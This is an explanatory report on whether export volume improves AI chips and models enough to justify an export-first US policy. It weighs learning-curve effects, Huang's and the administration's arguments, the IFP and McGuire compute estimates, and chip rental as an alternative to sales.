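# Does deployment volume improve AI chips and models enough to justify exporting first?

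## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An export-first strategy is a policy of selling AI chips, models and services abroad as widely as possible, on the view that market share secures a lasting lead. The AI chips in dispute are data-centre processors such as Nvidia's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend line. Supporters of the strategy in the United States also claim that selling more of the technology makes it better. A chipmaker with more orders gets more practice at making chips and has more money to design the next one, and a model developer with more users can learn from what those users do. Opponents favour export restriction, meaning legal limits on which AI chips, chipmaking tools or remote computing services sellers may supply to which countries or buyers. Many of them would grant that some such gain exists, but they think it is small compared with the compute (the computing power available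 to train and run AI models) that sales give rivals, above all China.

In December 2026 Washington is both promoting exports of American technology and restricting them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the United States is committed both to global adoption of American technology for commercial purposes and to keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security. Congress is close to writing limits on chip sales to China into the annual defence bill.

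### Export policy from 2022 to 2026

- October 2022: the Biden administration began requiring licences for exports of certain advanced computing chips to China, the start of the policy history that ABC News traced in *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).
- January 2025: in its last days the same administration issued the "diffusion rule", which sorted the world's countries into tiers and capped the number of advanced chips that most of them could buy. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.
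- July 2025: President Trump signed an order promoting exports of "full-stack" American AI, which means chips bundled with software, models and services. The White House, in a *Fact Sheet* (2025), listed it beside the AI Action Plan of the same month. The American AI Exports Program grew out of the order.
- December 2025: Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026 BIS followed with a rule under which it reviews licence applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case.
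- November 2026: BIS released an interim final rule on remote access, aimed at Chinese users who reach restricted chips through data centres in third countries.

The chip bills come next, and they are moving quickly. Republicans in Congress were already working to put three China-focused measures into the defence bill in July, a move that Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called a new escalation. Then a scandal gave them momentum. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days later. By 13 November lawmakers were pressing for at least four bills, according to Reuters, in *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026):

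- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips.
- The Chip Security Act would make companies track where advanced chips go.
- The MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment bound for China.
- The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department stop Chinese firms from renting overseas data centres to use Nvidia chips.

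On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026), which quotes Politico. The fullest account of what he approved is *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws partly on a Bloomberg report, so its details deserve some caution. According to Faisal, three bills go into the defence package, with the remote-access provisions merged into the Overwatch Act. Chipmakers could not sell Blackwell-class chips, which are one generation ahead of the H200, to China for at least 18 months. Congress would get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

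None of this was law in the first week of December. In Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65 percent. On 5 December, Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the Overwatch Act, which he sponsors, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

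The ban on Blackwell sales would change less than the headlines suggest, because the administration already bars those sales and the bill would write that policy into law. The 30-day window matters more because it covers the H200, but the H200 sales at stake are future ones. Faisal reported that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it took in $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. Estimates of how a China ban would affect Nvidia's output should therefore compare it with the sales Nvidia could make under a looser policy, because its present China sales are too small a baseline.

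Public opinion leans towards restriction. IANS reported that in a Ronald Reagan Institute survey published on 3 December, 64 percent of respondents said US semiconductor trade policy should prioritize preventing a Chinese military advantage in AI, while 24 percent preferred letting American firms sell their technology abroad. The question made respondents choose between the two aims, but the export-first claim is that selling abroad serves both. The answers therefore show which aim people care about more, but are weak evidence of whether they believe the claim.

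In September 2026 Trump ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The order kept the existing statutory definition of AI, as Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, and some agency web pages still use both terms. The "SI chips" in the November rule are ordinary AI chips, and Banks now calls the AI Overwatch Act "SI Overwatch".

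### China and everyone else

Washington treats chip exports to China and to third countries very differently, and the arguments about them differ too. A chip sold to a Chinese AI company adds directly to the main rival's compute. Countries in, say, the Gulf or Southeast Asia are not competing for the lead, so the worry about selling to data centres there is mostly diversion, which means that exported chips, or remote access to them, reach buyers who are barred from having them.

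Diversion is a real problem. At the Senate Banking Committee's *Protecting America's AI Advantage* hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Banks later told PBS News, in *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'* (2026), that Huang had known about it. Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia-powered capacity outside China without smuggling anything. Reuters reported in November that Chinese AI companies were trying to do this because they feared Washington would soon tighten the rules. So selling to third countries has some of the same downsides as selling to China, to a degree that depends on enforcement.

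### Three things "improvement" can mean

People who say that exports improve American AI may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One kind of improvement is a lower manufacturing cost per working chip. The design stays the same, but the factory wastes fewer wafers, tests faster and packages more reliably. Buyers may not see the saving, because the seller can keep its price up while chips are scarce.

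Another possible improvement is a better next chip, with more performance per dollar or per watt. Export revenue might pay for the engineers who design it, and experience with the current chip might help solve the next one's problems sooner. Generational carry-over is the part of the learning from one chip generation that still lowers costs in the next. It matters a good deal for China policy because the chip Washington opened to China is the older H200, and production experience on that chip helps the newer lines only as far as it carries over.

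The last is a more capable model, and the proposed mechanism is usage feedback, the improvement of a model through data from its users, which companies often call a data flywheel. A foreign company that buys Nvidia hardware and runs a Chinese model on it sends no usage data to OpenAI or Google. American developers get that data only when foreigners use American models, so a policy that exports chips alone could greatly raise chip output without giving those developers any more usage data. The "full-stack" packages of the July 2025 order would in principle increase both.

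A cheaper or better chip gives a developer more compute for the same money, and more compute usually produces a stronger model. But any developer who buys the chip gets that benefit. If a Chinese developer can buy it on the same terms as an American one, the improvement by itself does not extend the American lead.

### The learning curve

The best-developed part of the volume argument concerns the cheaper chip, and it rests on the learning curve: unit cost falls by a steady percentage each time cumulative output doubles. Cumulative output means all units of a product made so far. The pattern also goes by the name of Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer who described it for aircraft in 1936. In symbols,

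C(n) = C₁ × n^(−b)

where C₁ is the cost of the first unit, n is cumulative output, C(n) is the cost of the nth unit and b sets how steep the curve is. Doubling n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whatever n was to begin with. The learning rate, the percentage fall in unit cost for each doubling, is therefore

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

With an illustrative learning rate of 20 percent, 2^(−b) = 0.8, and b is about 0.32. If a chip costs $5,000 to make when the factory has produced a million, it will cost $4,000 at two million, $3,200 at four million and $2,560 at eight million. Each further 20 percent saving requires the factory to make as many chips as it has already made.

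For export policy the useful question is how much cost falls when foreign sales add some fraction to cumulative output. The first-unit cost cancels out, and the answer depends only on that fraction and on b. At the same 20 percent rate:

| Exports raise cumulative output by | Unit cost falls by about |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 25% | 7% |
| 100% | 20% |

These numbers are modest for anything short of a doubling. If cumulative output would double every year without the exports, adding 10 percent to it brings each point on the cost curve forward by about seven weeks. The percentage is easy to overstate because it applies to cumulative output, and people tend to think in annual sales. When cumulative output doubles yearly, about half of all chips ever made date from the past twelve months, so exports that add 10 percent to one year's production add only about 5 percent to the total.

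The formula describes a pattern but doesn't identify its cause. Costs also fall because time passes, engineers find better methods and equipment makers sell better tools, all of which tend to happen while output is growing. If these factors cause most of the decline, the table overstates the effect of exports.

### Safety-relevant leverage

Cheaper chips are valuable in themselves, but whether to export first depends on how sales affect safety-relevant leverage. This leverage is the ability to make AI development safer through enforceable conditions on compute, bargaining power in international agreements, or a lead that leaves time for caution.

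A lead is how far one country's AI developers are ahead of another's, measured in months of progress or as a ratio of compute. It helps safety by giving developers time for safety work. Developers who are a year ahead can hold a model back for three months of testing and still be nine months ahead, but the same delay would put developers with a two-month lead a month behind. When the lead is measured as a ratio of compute, sales that are small relative to the leader's stock can shrink it a lot. If American developers have ten times China's compute and sales double China's stock, the ratio falls to five to one, and the American side has to double its own, much larger stock to restore it.

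By contrast, a seller can attach conditions on compute only to chips that it sells or rents out. Faisal reported that on 30 November Nvidia announced it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that rent out AI chips, to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. The Chip Security Act would extend this idea by law. Tracking a chip's location is a start, though it doesn't show what someone is training on the chip. The November rule on remote access gives the US government another way to control rented chips.

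A government has bargaining power when it can supply or withhold something the other side wants. Chips already serve this purpose in trade diplomacy. Trump said that chip purchases came up at the October 2025 summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, and the opening of H200 exports followed within weeks. It is much less clear whether chips could also secure an agreement on AI safety, and a government that has already sold them has less left to offer.

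The three parts can conflict. A sale to China may shorten the lead but also give Washington a condition to enforce, while a total ban protects the lead but gives Washington no say over the chips that Chinese developers use instead.

### The steps in the argument

For exporting first to leave the United States with more safety-relevant leverage than restriction would, several things have to be true together.

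1. Export sales must add to total output. According to S&P Global Market Intelligence, as cited by ABC News, manufacturing capacity, advanced packaging and memory have all struggled to keep up with AI demand. In a shortage, a chip sold abroad may simply be one that an American buyer did not get, and cumulative output stays the same. Over several years foreign orders could persuade suppliers to build more capacity, so this step looks stronger in the long run than it does today.
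2. The extra output must cause costs to fall faster than they would have fallen anyway.
3. Export revenue and production experience must lead to a better next chip. American demand is already enormous. Capital spending by five large technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, by the International Energy Agency's count, with a 75 percent rise expected for 2026. Foreign sales have to make a difference on top of that.
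4. For models, foreign users must supply feedback that developers can use and could not get at home.
5. American developers must keep most of the gain. Some of it will leak out through spillover, the learning that one firm gains from another firm's production, and some goes straight to foreign buyers in the form of better chips.
6. Restriction must carry a cost that exporting avoids. The usual candidate is that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected home market and so speeds them up.
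7. Someone must use the resulting leverage for safety. A company that spends its whole lead on shipping the next model sooner gets no caution out of it, and a condition on chips binds only buyers who cannot easily get equally good chips elsewhere.

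## The case for exporting first

People who want to export first usually begin with market share, and only some of them also argue that sales improve the technology. Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, said in September 2025 that the race with China is about getting most of the world to use the American "stack" of chips, models and applications, and that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, said in an interview after the AI Action Plan came out that the United States will have won if the American stack has 80 percent of the world market in five years, and lost if Huawei chips and models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek have that share.

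The competition that worries Sacks and Krishnan is real, especially in poorer countries. DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in 140 markets, including Brazil and India, in the weeks after its release, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Huawei now offers a platform with DeepSeek's models in countries including Thailand, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, according to Stoll's *China Makes Major Move To Challenge U.S. For Key Tech Dominance*. But someone in Brazil who uses a Chinese model may be using it on Nvidia hardware, so DeepSeek downloads don't measure Huawei's chip sales.

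In his opening remarks at the Senate hearing on 3 December, Tim Scott said the race is "not simply about market share" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A large share is useful if it leads to better technology or more safety-relevant leverage, and supporters of exporting first have to argue separately that it does.

### Jensen Huang's version

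Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the fullest case for exporting first in an April 2026 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He describes AI as a five-layer cake of energy, chips, data centres, models and applications. He thinks the United States should try to win every layer, and that chip restrictions sacrifice the chip layer to protect a few model companies.

He argues that export restrictions cannot stop China from building capable models, because it already has a lot of chips, abundant energy and about half the world's AI researchers. Many of those models are open, so anyone can download and run them. In his view, if Chinese researchers work on Nvidia hardware, the models they release will run best on it, and countries that adopt the models will want American chips. If the researchers work on Huawei hardware instead, the spread of their models will sell Huawei chips in India,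 the Middle East and Africa.

Huang doesn't propose selling China everything. He told Patel that American labs should get the best chips first and in the largest numbers. He also argued on safety grounds that treating China as an enemy gets in the way of talks between researchers about what AI should not be used for. When Patel pressed him on Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, Huang agreed that it would be bad for a Chinese company to reach that level first. He accepted that sales would add to China's compute ("of course we're going to send them compute. So what?"), but he thinks the benefits are larger.

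By December he was more restrained. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he listed three principles: the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country, and open models are important to innovation. He did not ask the senators to allow more sales to China, and said Nvidia's job is to comply with whatever policy the government sets.

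Nvidia would make a great deal of money from the policy Huang recommends, which is a good reason to check his factual claims but doesn't settle whether his argument is right. Academics at the Internet Governance Project made much the same argument in May 2026. The case contains four separate claims, and its supporters don't all rely on the same ones.

### Volume lowers cost

This claim applies the learning curve to exports. It holds only if foreign orders add to total output, the extra output lowers costs faster than they would have fallen anyway, and American buyers get some of the saving. The production experience goes first to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for both Nvidia and its competitors.

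The leading advocates rely on this claim less than one might expect. Krishnan and Sacks discuss market share but hardly mention cost. Ron Wright, co-founder of the National Artificial Intelligence Association, a business coalition, comes closest. He argued in *America won’t win the AI race by ceding markets* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that global sales finance next-generation manufacturing, though this is more about funding than about learning from experience.

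Huang's comments about scale are mostly about Chinese chipmakers. He warned Patel that conceding China would let them develop scale of their own. If volume matters that much for Huawei, it should matter for Nvidia too, but the two companies would learn very different amounts from the same sales. At the illustrative 20 percent learning rate used earlier, a million extra chips would lower unit cost by about 3 percent for a company that had already made ten million, and by 20 percent for a company that had made one million. So the learning curve supports Huang's worry about Huawei more strongly than it supports the claim that exports improve Nvidia's chips.

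### Revenue pays for research

Wright and the Internet Governance Project argue that foreign sales fund the research that keeps American companies ahead. The Project cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that export controls cut the revenue of affected American companies by 8.9 percent on average, though lower revenue does not necessarily mean less research.

One of Huang's figures makes the link to better chips plausible. He told Patel that Nvidia's Blackwell generation is 50 times as good as Hopper, the generation that includes the H200, and that better transistors account for a gain of only about 75 percent. If those figures are right, the remaining factor of nearly 29 comes from architecture, networking and software, which a research budget pays for.

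But the claim also requires extra foreign revenue to change what a company designs, and the same interview is evidence against that. Patel asked why Nvidia doesn't develop several very different kinds of chip at once. "Oh, we could. It's just that we don't have a better idea," Huang replied, adding that with more money he would put more behind the existing architecture. *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* (Smith, 2026) put Nvidia's profit at up to $120 billion a year, so the company seems unlikely to be short of research money. The argument may work better for smaller chipmakers, or for Nvidia itself if demand at home collapsed. As Axios pointed out, Washington also weakens the argument by taking a cut of sales to China, a quarter of the proceeds under the H200 policy.

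Krishnan argues that American sales to China take revenue from companies like Huawei and so slow their technological progress. This argument could hold even if exports didn't improve American chips, but it assumes that Huawei's progress depends on its sales. State funding or a shortage of manufacturing capacity might matter more.

### Developers stay with the tools they know

Huang puts the most weight on this claim. Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, its software platform, and Huang thinks leaving such a platform is slow and expensive. He compares CUDA to x86 and Arm, the processor designs that have dominated PCs and phones for decades. In remarks that Fortune (2025) reported, he called it a mistake to keep China's researchers from building on American tools. Sacks makes a similar point, comparing the competition to one between app stores, in which he says the platform with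 the most developers wins.

Deployment could also improve the technology outside the factory. Developers who use CUDA publish code, methods and open models that work well on Nvidia chips, and American companies can use them. If software accounts for much of the gain between chip generations, these contributions could matter more than manufacturing experience.

The claim supports selling to China only if switching is hard enough to keep developers in place even when a government wants them to leave, and if what they publish helps American developers more than Chinese ones. Patel doubted the first condition, noting that Anthropic already runs its models on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Tesla and Apple also sold very good products in China for years without locking buyers in. Huang answered that moving a model takes a lot of work, that models run less well elsewhere,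 and that "we are not a car".

Both seem partly right. A frontier lab can afford engineers to move its models between chips, while a small company will probably use whatever works out of the box. So lock-in is likely to be weakest among the labs whose progress determines who leads in AI.

### Denial builds up a rival

All the supporters named so far make some form of this claim. Huang told Patel that restrictions had accelerated China's chip industry, citing Huawei's record year and the Chinese chip companies that have gone public. He says Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 percent to zero. In May he said the policy had "largely backfired", according to PC Gamer's *In China we have now dropped to zero*.

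For other countries, the argument is about alliances. Sacks says a Gulf state that cannot buy American chips will buy Chinese ones, as he thinks happened with 5G networks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, complained in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that the Biden administration's diffusion rule had put partners like India in a second tier.

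In China's case, the claim holds only if Chinese companies would have kept buying American chips had Washington allowed it, and if losing those chips made Huawei improve faster than competing with them would have. In September 2025 Beijing told its big technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips. Axios suggested that Beijing may have accepted Krishnan's reasoning that American sales hold Huawei back. But the order also shows that Beijing can give Huawei a protected market whatever Washington allows.

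Smith notes that export controls cover both AI chips and the equipment for making them, and that there is very little debate about controlling the equipment. The open question is therefore how much a chip ban helps Huawei while the equipment controls still limit what Chinese factories can make.

Smith also thinks Huang contradicts himself. If China could do just as well by wiring together many older chips, it is hard to see why anyone pays so much for Nvidia's. Patel raised a similar point, and Huang replied that people without a better choice take the only one they have. That reasonably explains why Huawei gains customers, but it also implies that Nvidia's chips would give Chinese developers more useful compute than they have now, which is what opponents of exporting worry about.

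### The AI Action Plan and the exports program

Krishnan largely developed the July 2025 AI Action Plan, according to *Inside White House AI Policy* from Law, disrupted. The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure and international partnerships. Its main export recommendation, quoted in *Promoting the Stack* by the think tank IAPS, was that the Commerce Department gather proposals for full-stack export packages from groups of companies. Agencies such as the Export-Import Bank would then help arrange deals that meet American security requirements.

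Trump turned this into policy with Executive Order 14320, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). A full-stack package has five layers:

1. Hardware and infrastructure, including chips, servers, data-centre storage, cloud services and networking
2. Data pipelines and labelling systems
3. AI models and systems
4. Security for those models and systems
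5. Applications for particular uses, such as healthcare or agriculture

The order also makes federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance available to the chosen packages. Its stated aims are worldwide adoption, stronger alliances, continued American dominance and less dependence on adversaries' technology, but they do not include improving American AI through exports.

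Commerce set the detailed conditions in a call for proposals in the Federal Register (2026):

- A US company must lead each group.
- Commerce presumes that the hardware has enough American content if at least 51 percent of its value comes from the United States. Packages below that mark can still qualify.
- Americans must own and control at least 51 percent of any company that owns a model in the package. An open model from elsewhere can qualify if an American-controlled company deploys and supports it, unless its developer comes from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.
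- No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a country of concern.
- In exceptional cases a foreign company may supply the main hardware or the models, but only in a package for its own country.

Chosen packages may get help from American diplomats, faster review of export licences and referrals for federal financing. The Commerce Department does not guarantee a licence or financing.

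Companies had submitted 78 applications to the American AI Exports Program by the 30 June deadline (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports Program*, 2026). That was about three times what officials had expected (IANS, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). On 16 November Commerce named the first 33 packages in the program, now called the American SI Exports Program. US diplomats will offer them to foreign buyers from a "menu" (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026).

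The packages differ in what they would add to volume. Salesforce's package runs on its own cloud architecture on US infrastructure, so it could win many foreign users without exporting any chips. A separate agreement with Qatar covers tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips (US Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). A second phase of the exports program, which opened for applications on 30 November, lets companies apply for single deals without the full stack. If many of those deals turn out to be hardware sales, the program will produce less usage feedback than its original design suggested.

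It is also unclear how many sales the program will cause. Winter-Levy and Tawil warned in *It’s Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) that it could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. Commerce's call for proposals partly addresses this by favouring markets where American support could sway buyers choosing between American and Chinese technology. The first packages are less than three weeks old, so there is little evidence either way.

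### Who wants to sell to China

Supporters agree on selling widely to most of the world but disagree about China. According to TrendForce, Sacks said in June 2025 that the best American chips should not go there, but he objected to government oversight of every GPU sale worldwide. He sees a compelling case for selling China older chips, because a total ban would make it more eager to do without American technology. Krishnan made a similar argument in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025). The older chips in question were then Nvidia's H20 and a comparable AMD chip, and the administration has since allowed sales of the stronger H200. The Lexington Institute, in *Global Dominance for U.S. AI Tech Stack is a National Security Goal*, wants China included because American companies have to make sales to dominate globally, but it too would withhold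 Blackwell chips.

| Supporter | Sales to China | Sales to other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Huang | Yes, with the newest chips going to Americans first | As widely as possible |
| Lexington Institute | Yes, below the best chips | Yes |
| Sacks | Older chips only | Yes, including the Gulf states |
| Krishnan | Older chips, in small numbers | Yes, with the 2025 UAE deal as a model |
| American SI Exports Program | None | Yes, subject to export controls |

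The administration also restricts exports to some other countries. The week it named the 33 packages, Commerce began requiring licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting rules. The same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also formally rescinded the diffusion rule.

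The disagreement over China affects some of the four claims more than others. A chip sold in India adds as much to output and revenue as the same chip sold at the same price in China, and it adds to China's compute only if it is diverted there. Someone who accepts the cost and revenue claims can therefore support a large export drive and still oppose sales to China. Huang's developer argument depends more on selling to China, because half the researchers he wants to keep on CUDA are there.

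## The case for restricting chips, and for renting them out

The case for restriction starts with China's shortage of compute. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), former State Department official Chris McGuire argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation. That leaves compute as the one clear American advantage. Huang cites many of the same Chinese strengths as evidence that restrictions cannot work, while McGuire sees them as the reason to restrict chip exports.

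He estimated that three million H200s sold in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029. They would account for only about 9 percent of the compute Nvidia produced that year. If four large Chinese companies split them evenly, each could build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest one operating in late 2025.

Sales on that scale have not happened. The January 2026 rule caps shipments of each chip to China at half the number sold for use in the United States, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank. Nvidia had sold an estimated two million H200s by then, and American buyers had moved on to newer chips. So the cap allowed about one million at most, a third of what McGuire assumed. Nvidia has since stopped selling even the licensed ones. His estimate is best read as what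 China could gain if both governments allowed unrestricted sales.

### What a Blackwell sale would do to the lead

The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, analyzed the numbers for a newer chip, the B30A, in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). Nvidia planned this cut-down Blackwell for China, but Trump declined to approve it. It would reportedly have had one processor die (the piece of silicon that does the calculations) instead of the flagship B300's two, and half the memory, at about half the price.

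A limit on what each chip can do achieves little if the buyer can order twice as many. IFP estimated that a cluster of B30As with the computing power of a B300 cluster would cost 10 percent more for servers, twice as much for networking and 20 percent less for energy. Weighting each item by its share of a cluster's cost gives

0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 ≈ 1.24

A Chinese lab would pay about a quarter more than an American one for the same compute, and IFP thinks state subsidies could easily cover the difference.

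IFP then estimated how much new compute American companies would get in 2026 for each unit that Chinese companies got. It assumed that American chip designers would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Chinese designers the equivalent of 167,000, and that American companies would get three-quarters of the American chips that did not go to China. The results depend on whether chipmakers can expand supply to meet the Chinese orders.

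| What happens in 2026 | US lead if supply expands | US lead if supply is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | 31x | 31x |
| Ban, with smuggling of 4% of US chips | 11.7x | 11.2x |
| Nvidia sells China 26% of its planned output | 4.0x | 3.3x |
| Nvidia sells China 45% of its planned output | 2.4x | 1.7x |
| All US chipmakers sell heavily to China | 1.6x | 0.9x (China ahead) |

The columns differ less than the arguments about shortages might suggest. Even if supply expands and American buyers lose nothing, sales at about Nvidia's pre-2022 Chinese share cut the lead from 11.7x to 4.0x. Most of the fall in the ratio comes from the chips China gains. IFP leaves out any improvement in American chips that the extra sales might bring, so its figures show how large a loss that improvement would have to offset.

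There are three reasons to be cautious about the size of the drop. The 31x figure assumes perfect enforcement, so 11x or 12x is a fairer starting point. The ratios also cover only one year's new chips, while IFP put the existing American advantage in AI supercomputers at about fivefold. Finally, they leave out American chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so they overstate the lead under a ban.

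### Would selling hold Huawei back?

IFP and McGuire both argue that Huawei could not fill the market Nvidia leaves in China, because controls on chipmaking equipment already limit how many chips it can make. IFP also expects Beijing to reserve some customers for Huawei whether or not Nvidia can sell there. Two months after Trump approved H200 sales, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that the decision helped Chinese companies with their short-term compute shortage but did not appear to be changing China's push to build its own chips. IFP would instead limit Huawei's supply by banning all sales to China of immersion lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers, and by enforcing the controls on high-bandwidth memory more tightly.

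One of their predictions looks weaker now. McGuire thought Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, and IFP expected such restrictions to be short-lived or to narrow if Beijing cared about keeping up. A year later, Nvidia expects no revenue from China. If Beijing's resistance is the main reason, Chinese leaders are more willing to accept a compute shortage to help Huawei than either expected. In that case, allowing H200 sales is less dangerous than McGuire feared, and less useful for holding Huawei back.

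McGuire also thinks sales to China could reduce American companies' market share elsewhere. He found no evidence of any large AI data centre outside China owned and operated by a Chinese company, and he attributes this mainly to the chip shortage in China. With a few million H200s, Chinese cloud companies could build subsidised data centres in other countries and compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

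### A sold chip runs any model

Kratsios, like Sacks, has compared AI exports to 5G networks. Laura Hiscott argues in *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the comparison fails because a country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment has to use Huawei's software with it, while the owner of an Nvidia chip can run any model on it. Of 103 models that Chinese developers released in 2024, 100 were trained on American hardware.

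Opponents of sales also doubt that Nvidia's software ties buyers down for long. A September 2025 article from CNAS points out that Google DeepMind relied on Nvidia GPUs for its early breakthroughs and now trains its Gemini models on Google's own chips. It calls Nvidia's chips "less of an addiction than a gateway drug". Few companies can design both a competitive chip and the software for it, as Google did, but China's largest AI companies are among them, and their government is pushing them to switch.

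### How much depends on very capable AI arriving soon

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for restricting chips on grounds of timing in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips to build and probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that if China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, he thought even a temporary lead might become a lasting one. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and needs enormous numbers of chips itself, so its commercial interest in restriction is about as clear as Nvidia's in exports.

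This argument depends heavily on short timelines. If very capable AI is two or three years away, setting China back by that long covers most of the period that matters, and any extra effort a ban prompts at Huawei comes too late. If it is fifteen years away, Chinese chipmakers have time to catch up. That gives much more weight to the warning in Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) that a ban makes China better at producing its own chips and eventually weakens American leadership.

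McGuire's estimate is also most worrying on short timelines. He notes that the compute in a frontier training run has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018. If that continued, a frontier run three years from now would use around 74 times as much as one today, and a single batch of H200s sold this year would matter little by then. (Regular sales of newer chips would be another matter.)

The other arguments don't depend on whether very capable AI arrives in 2027 or 2045. In either case, compute can be China's scarcest input and a sold chip can run any model. IFP's case for equipment controls may be stronger on longer timelines, since IFP cites one analyst's view that China is unlikely to gain much capability in immersion lithography within ten years.

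### Renting access instead of selling hardware

Some people who want to protect America's lead also want to serve foreign demand, and they propose renting out access to chips through the cloud instead of exporting them. The idea goes back at least to CNAS's *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (2023), which called the Biden administration's chip controls too blunt and warned that they could damage American companies' market dominance. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim applied it to China in *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), after Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H20s there in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

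Under their proposal, an American cloud company would buy the chips and rent Chinese customers remote access to them. Nvidia cannot take back chips it sells outright, while a cloud company can shut off access at any time and check who its customers are. Each renewal is also a chance to negotiate, and renewals come up more often than chip purchases, since buyers replace their chips only every three or four years. American companies earn money both when Nvidia sells the chip and when the cloud company rents it out.

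Renting chips out provides nearly the same benefits of volume as selling them. Either way, TSMC makes the same chip and gains the same production experience, and Nvidia gets paid. Renting could reduce volume somewhat, because a cloud company can share its chips among customers who are busy at different times and so may need fewer for the same work. Volume would fall more if customers refused to rent.

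Renting only partly prevents the transfer of compute. A Chinese lab that rents 10,000 chips for six months can train a model on them and keep it after the contract ends. Cutting off access only prevents further training. Renting therefore works well to stop China from gradually building up a stock of chips it could later use for anything, but much less well to limit what Chinese labs train in the next year or two. Someone who accepts Amodei's timeline has reason to oppose rentals to Chinese labs as well as sales.

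In May 2026, Noah Tan of the Carnegie Endowment described renting as two loopholes, since Chinese companies can rent American chips in third countries or directly from data centres in the United States. He thinks it makes sense to close both together, as the Remote Access Security Act would. Because Congress and the Commerce Department are both acting against remote access, Egan and Heim's proposal has better prospects in third countries than in China.

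Another kind of condition limits how many chips can be sold. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Tan argue that the rules should keep America ahead in total compute, rather than keep China a chip generation behind as they do now.

### Conditions on exports to everyone else

Dean Ball, the primary staff author of Trump's 2025 export order, explained its purpose that November in Hyperdimensional's *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"*. Ball mainly wanted more data centres in other countries while American companies still led the market. One of the reasons comes close to a volume argument. Ball argues that the world may run short of advanced chip production by the late 2020s, and that foreign demand would signal to TSMC that it should keep expanding its American production. This is a claim about capacity, and Ball doesn't say that the extra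 output would make the chips better.

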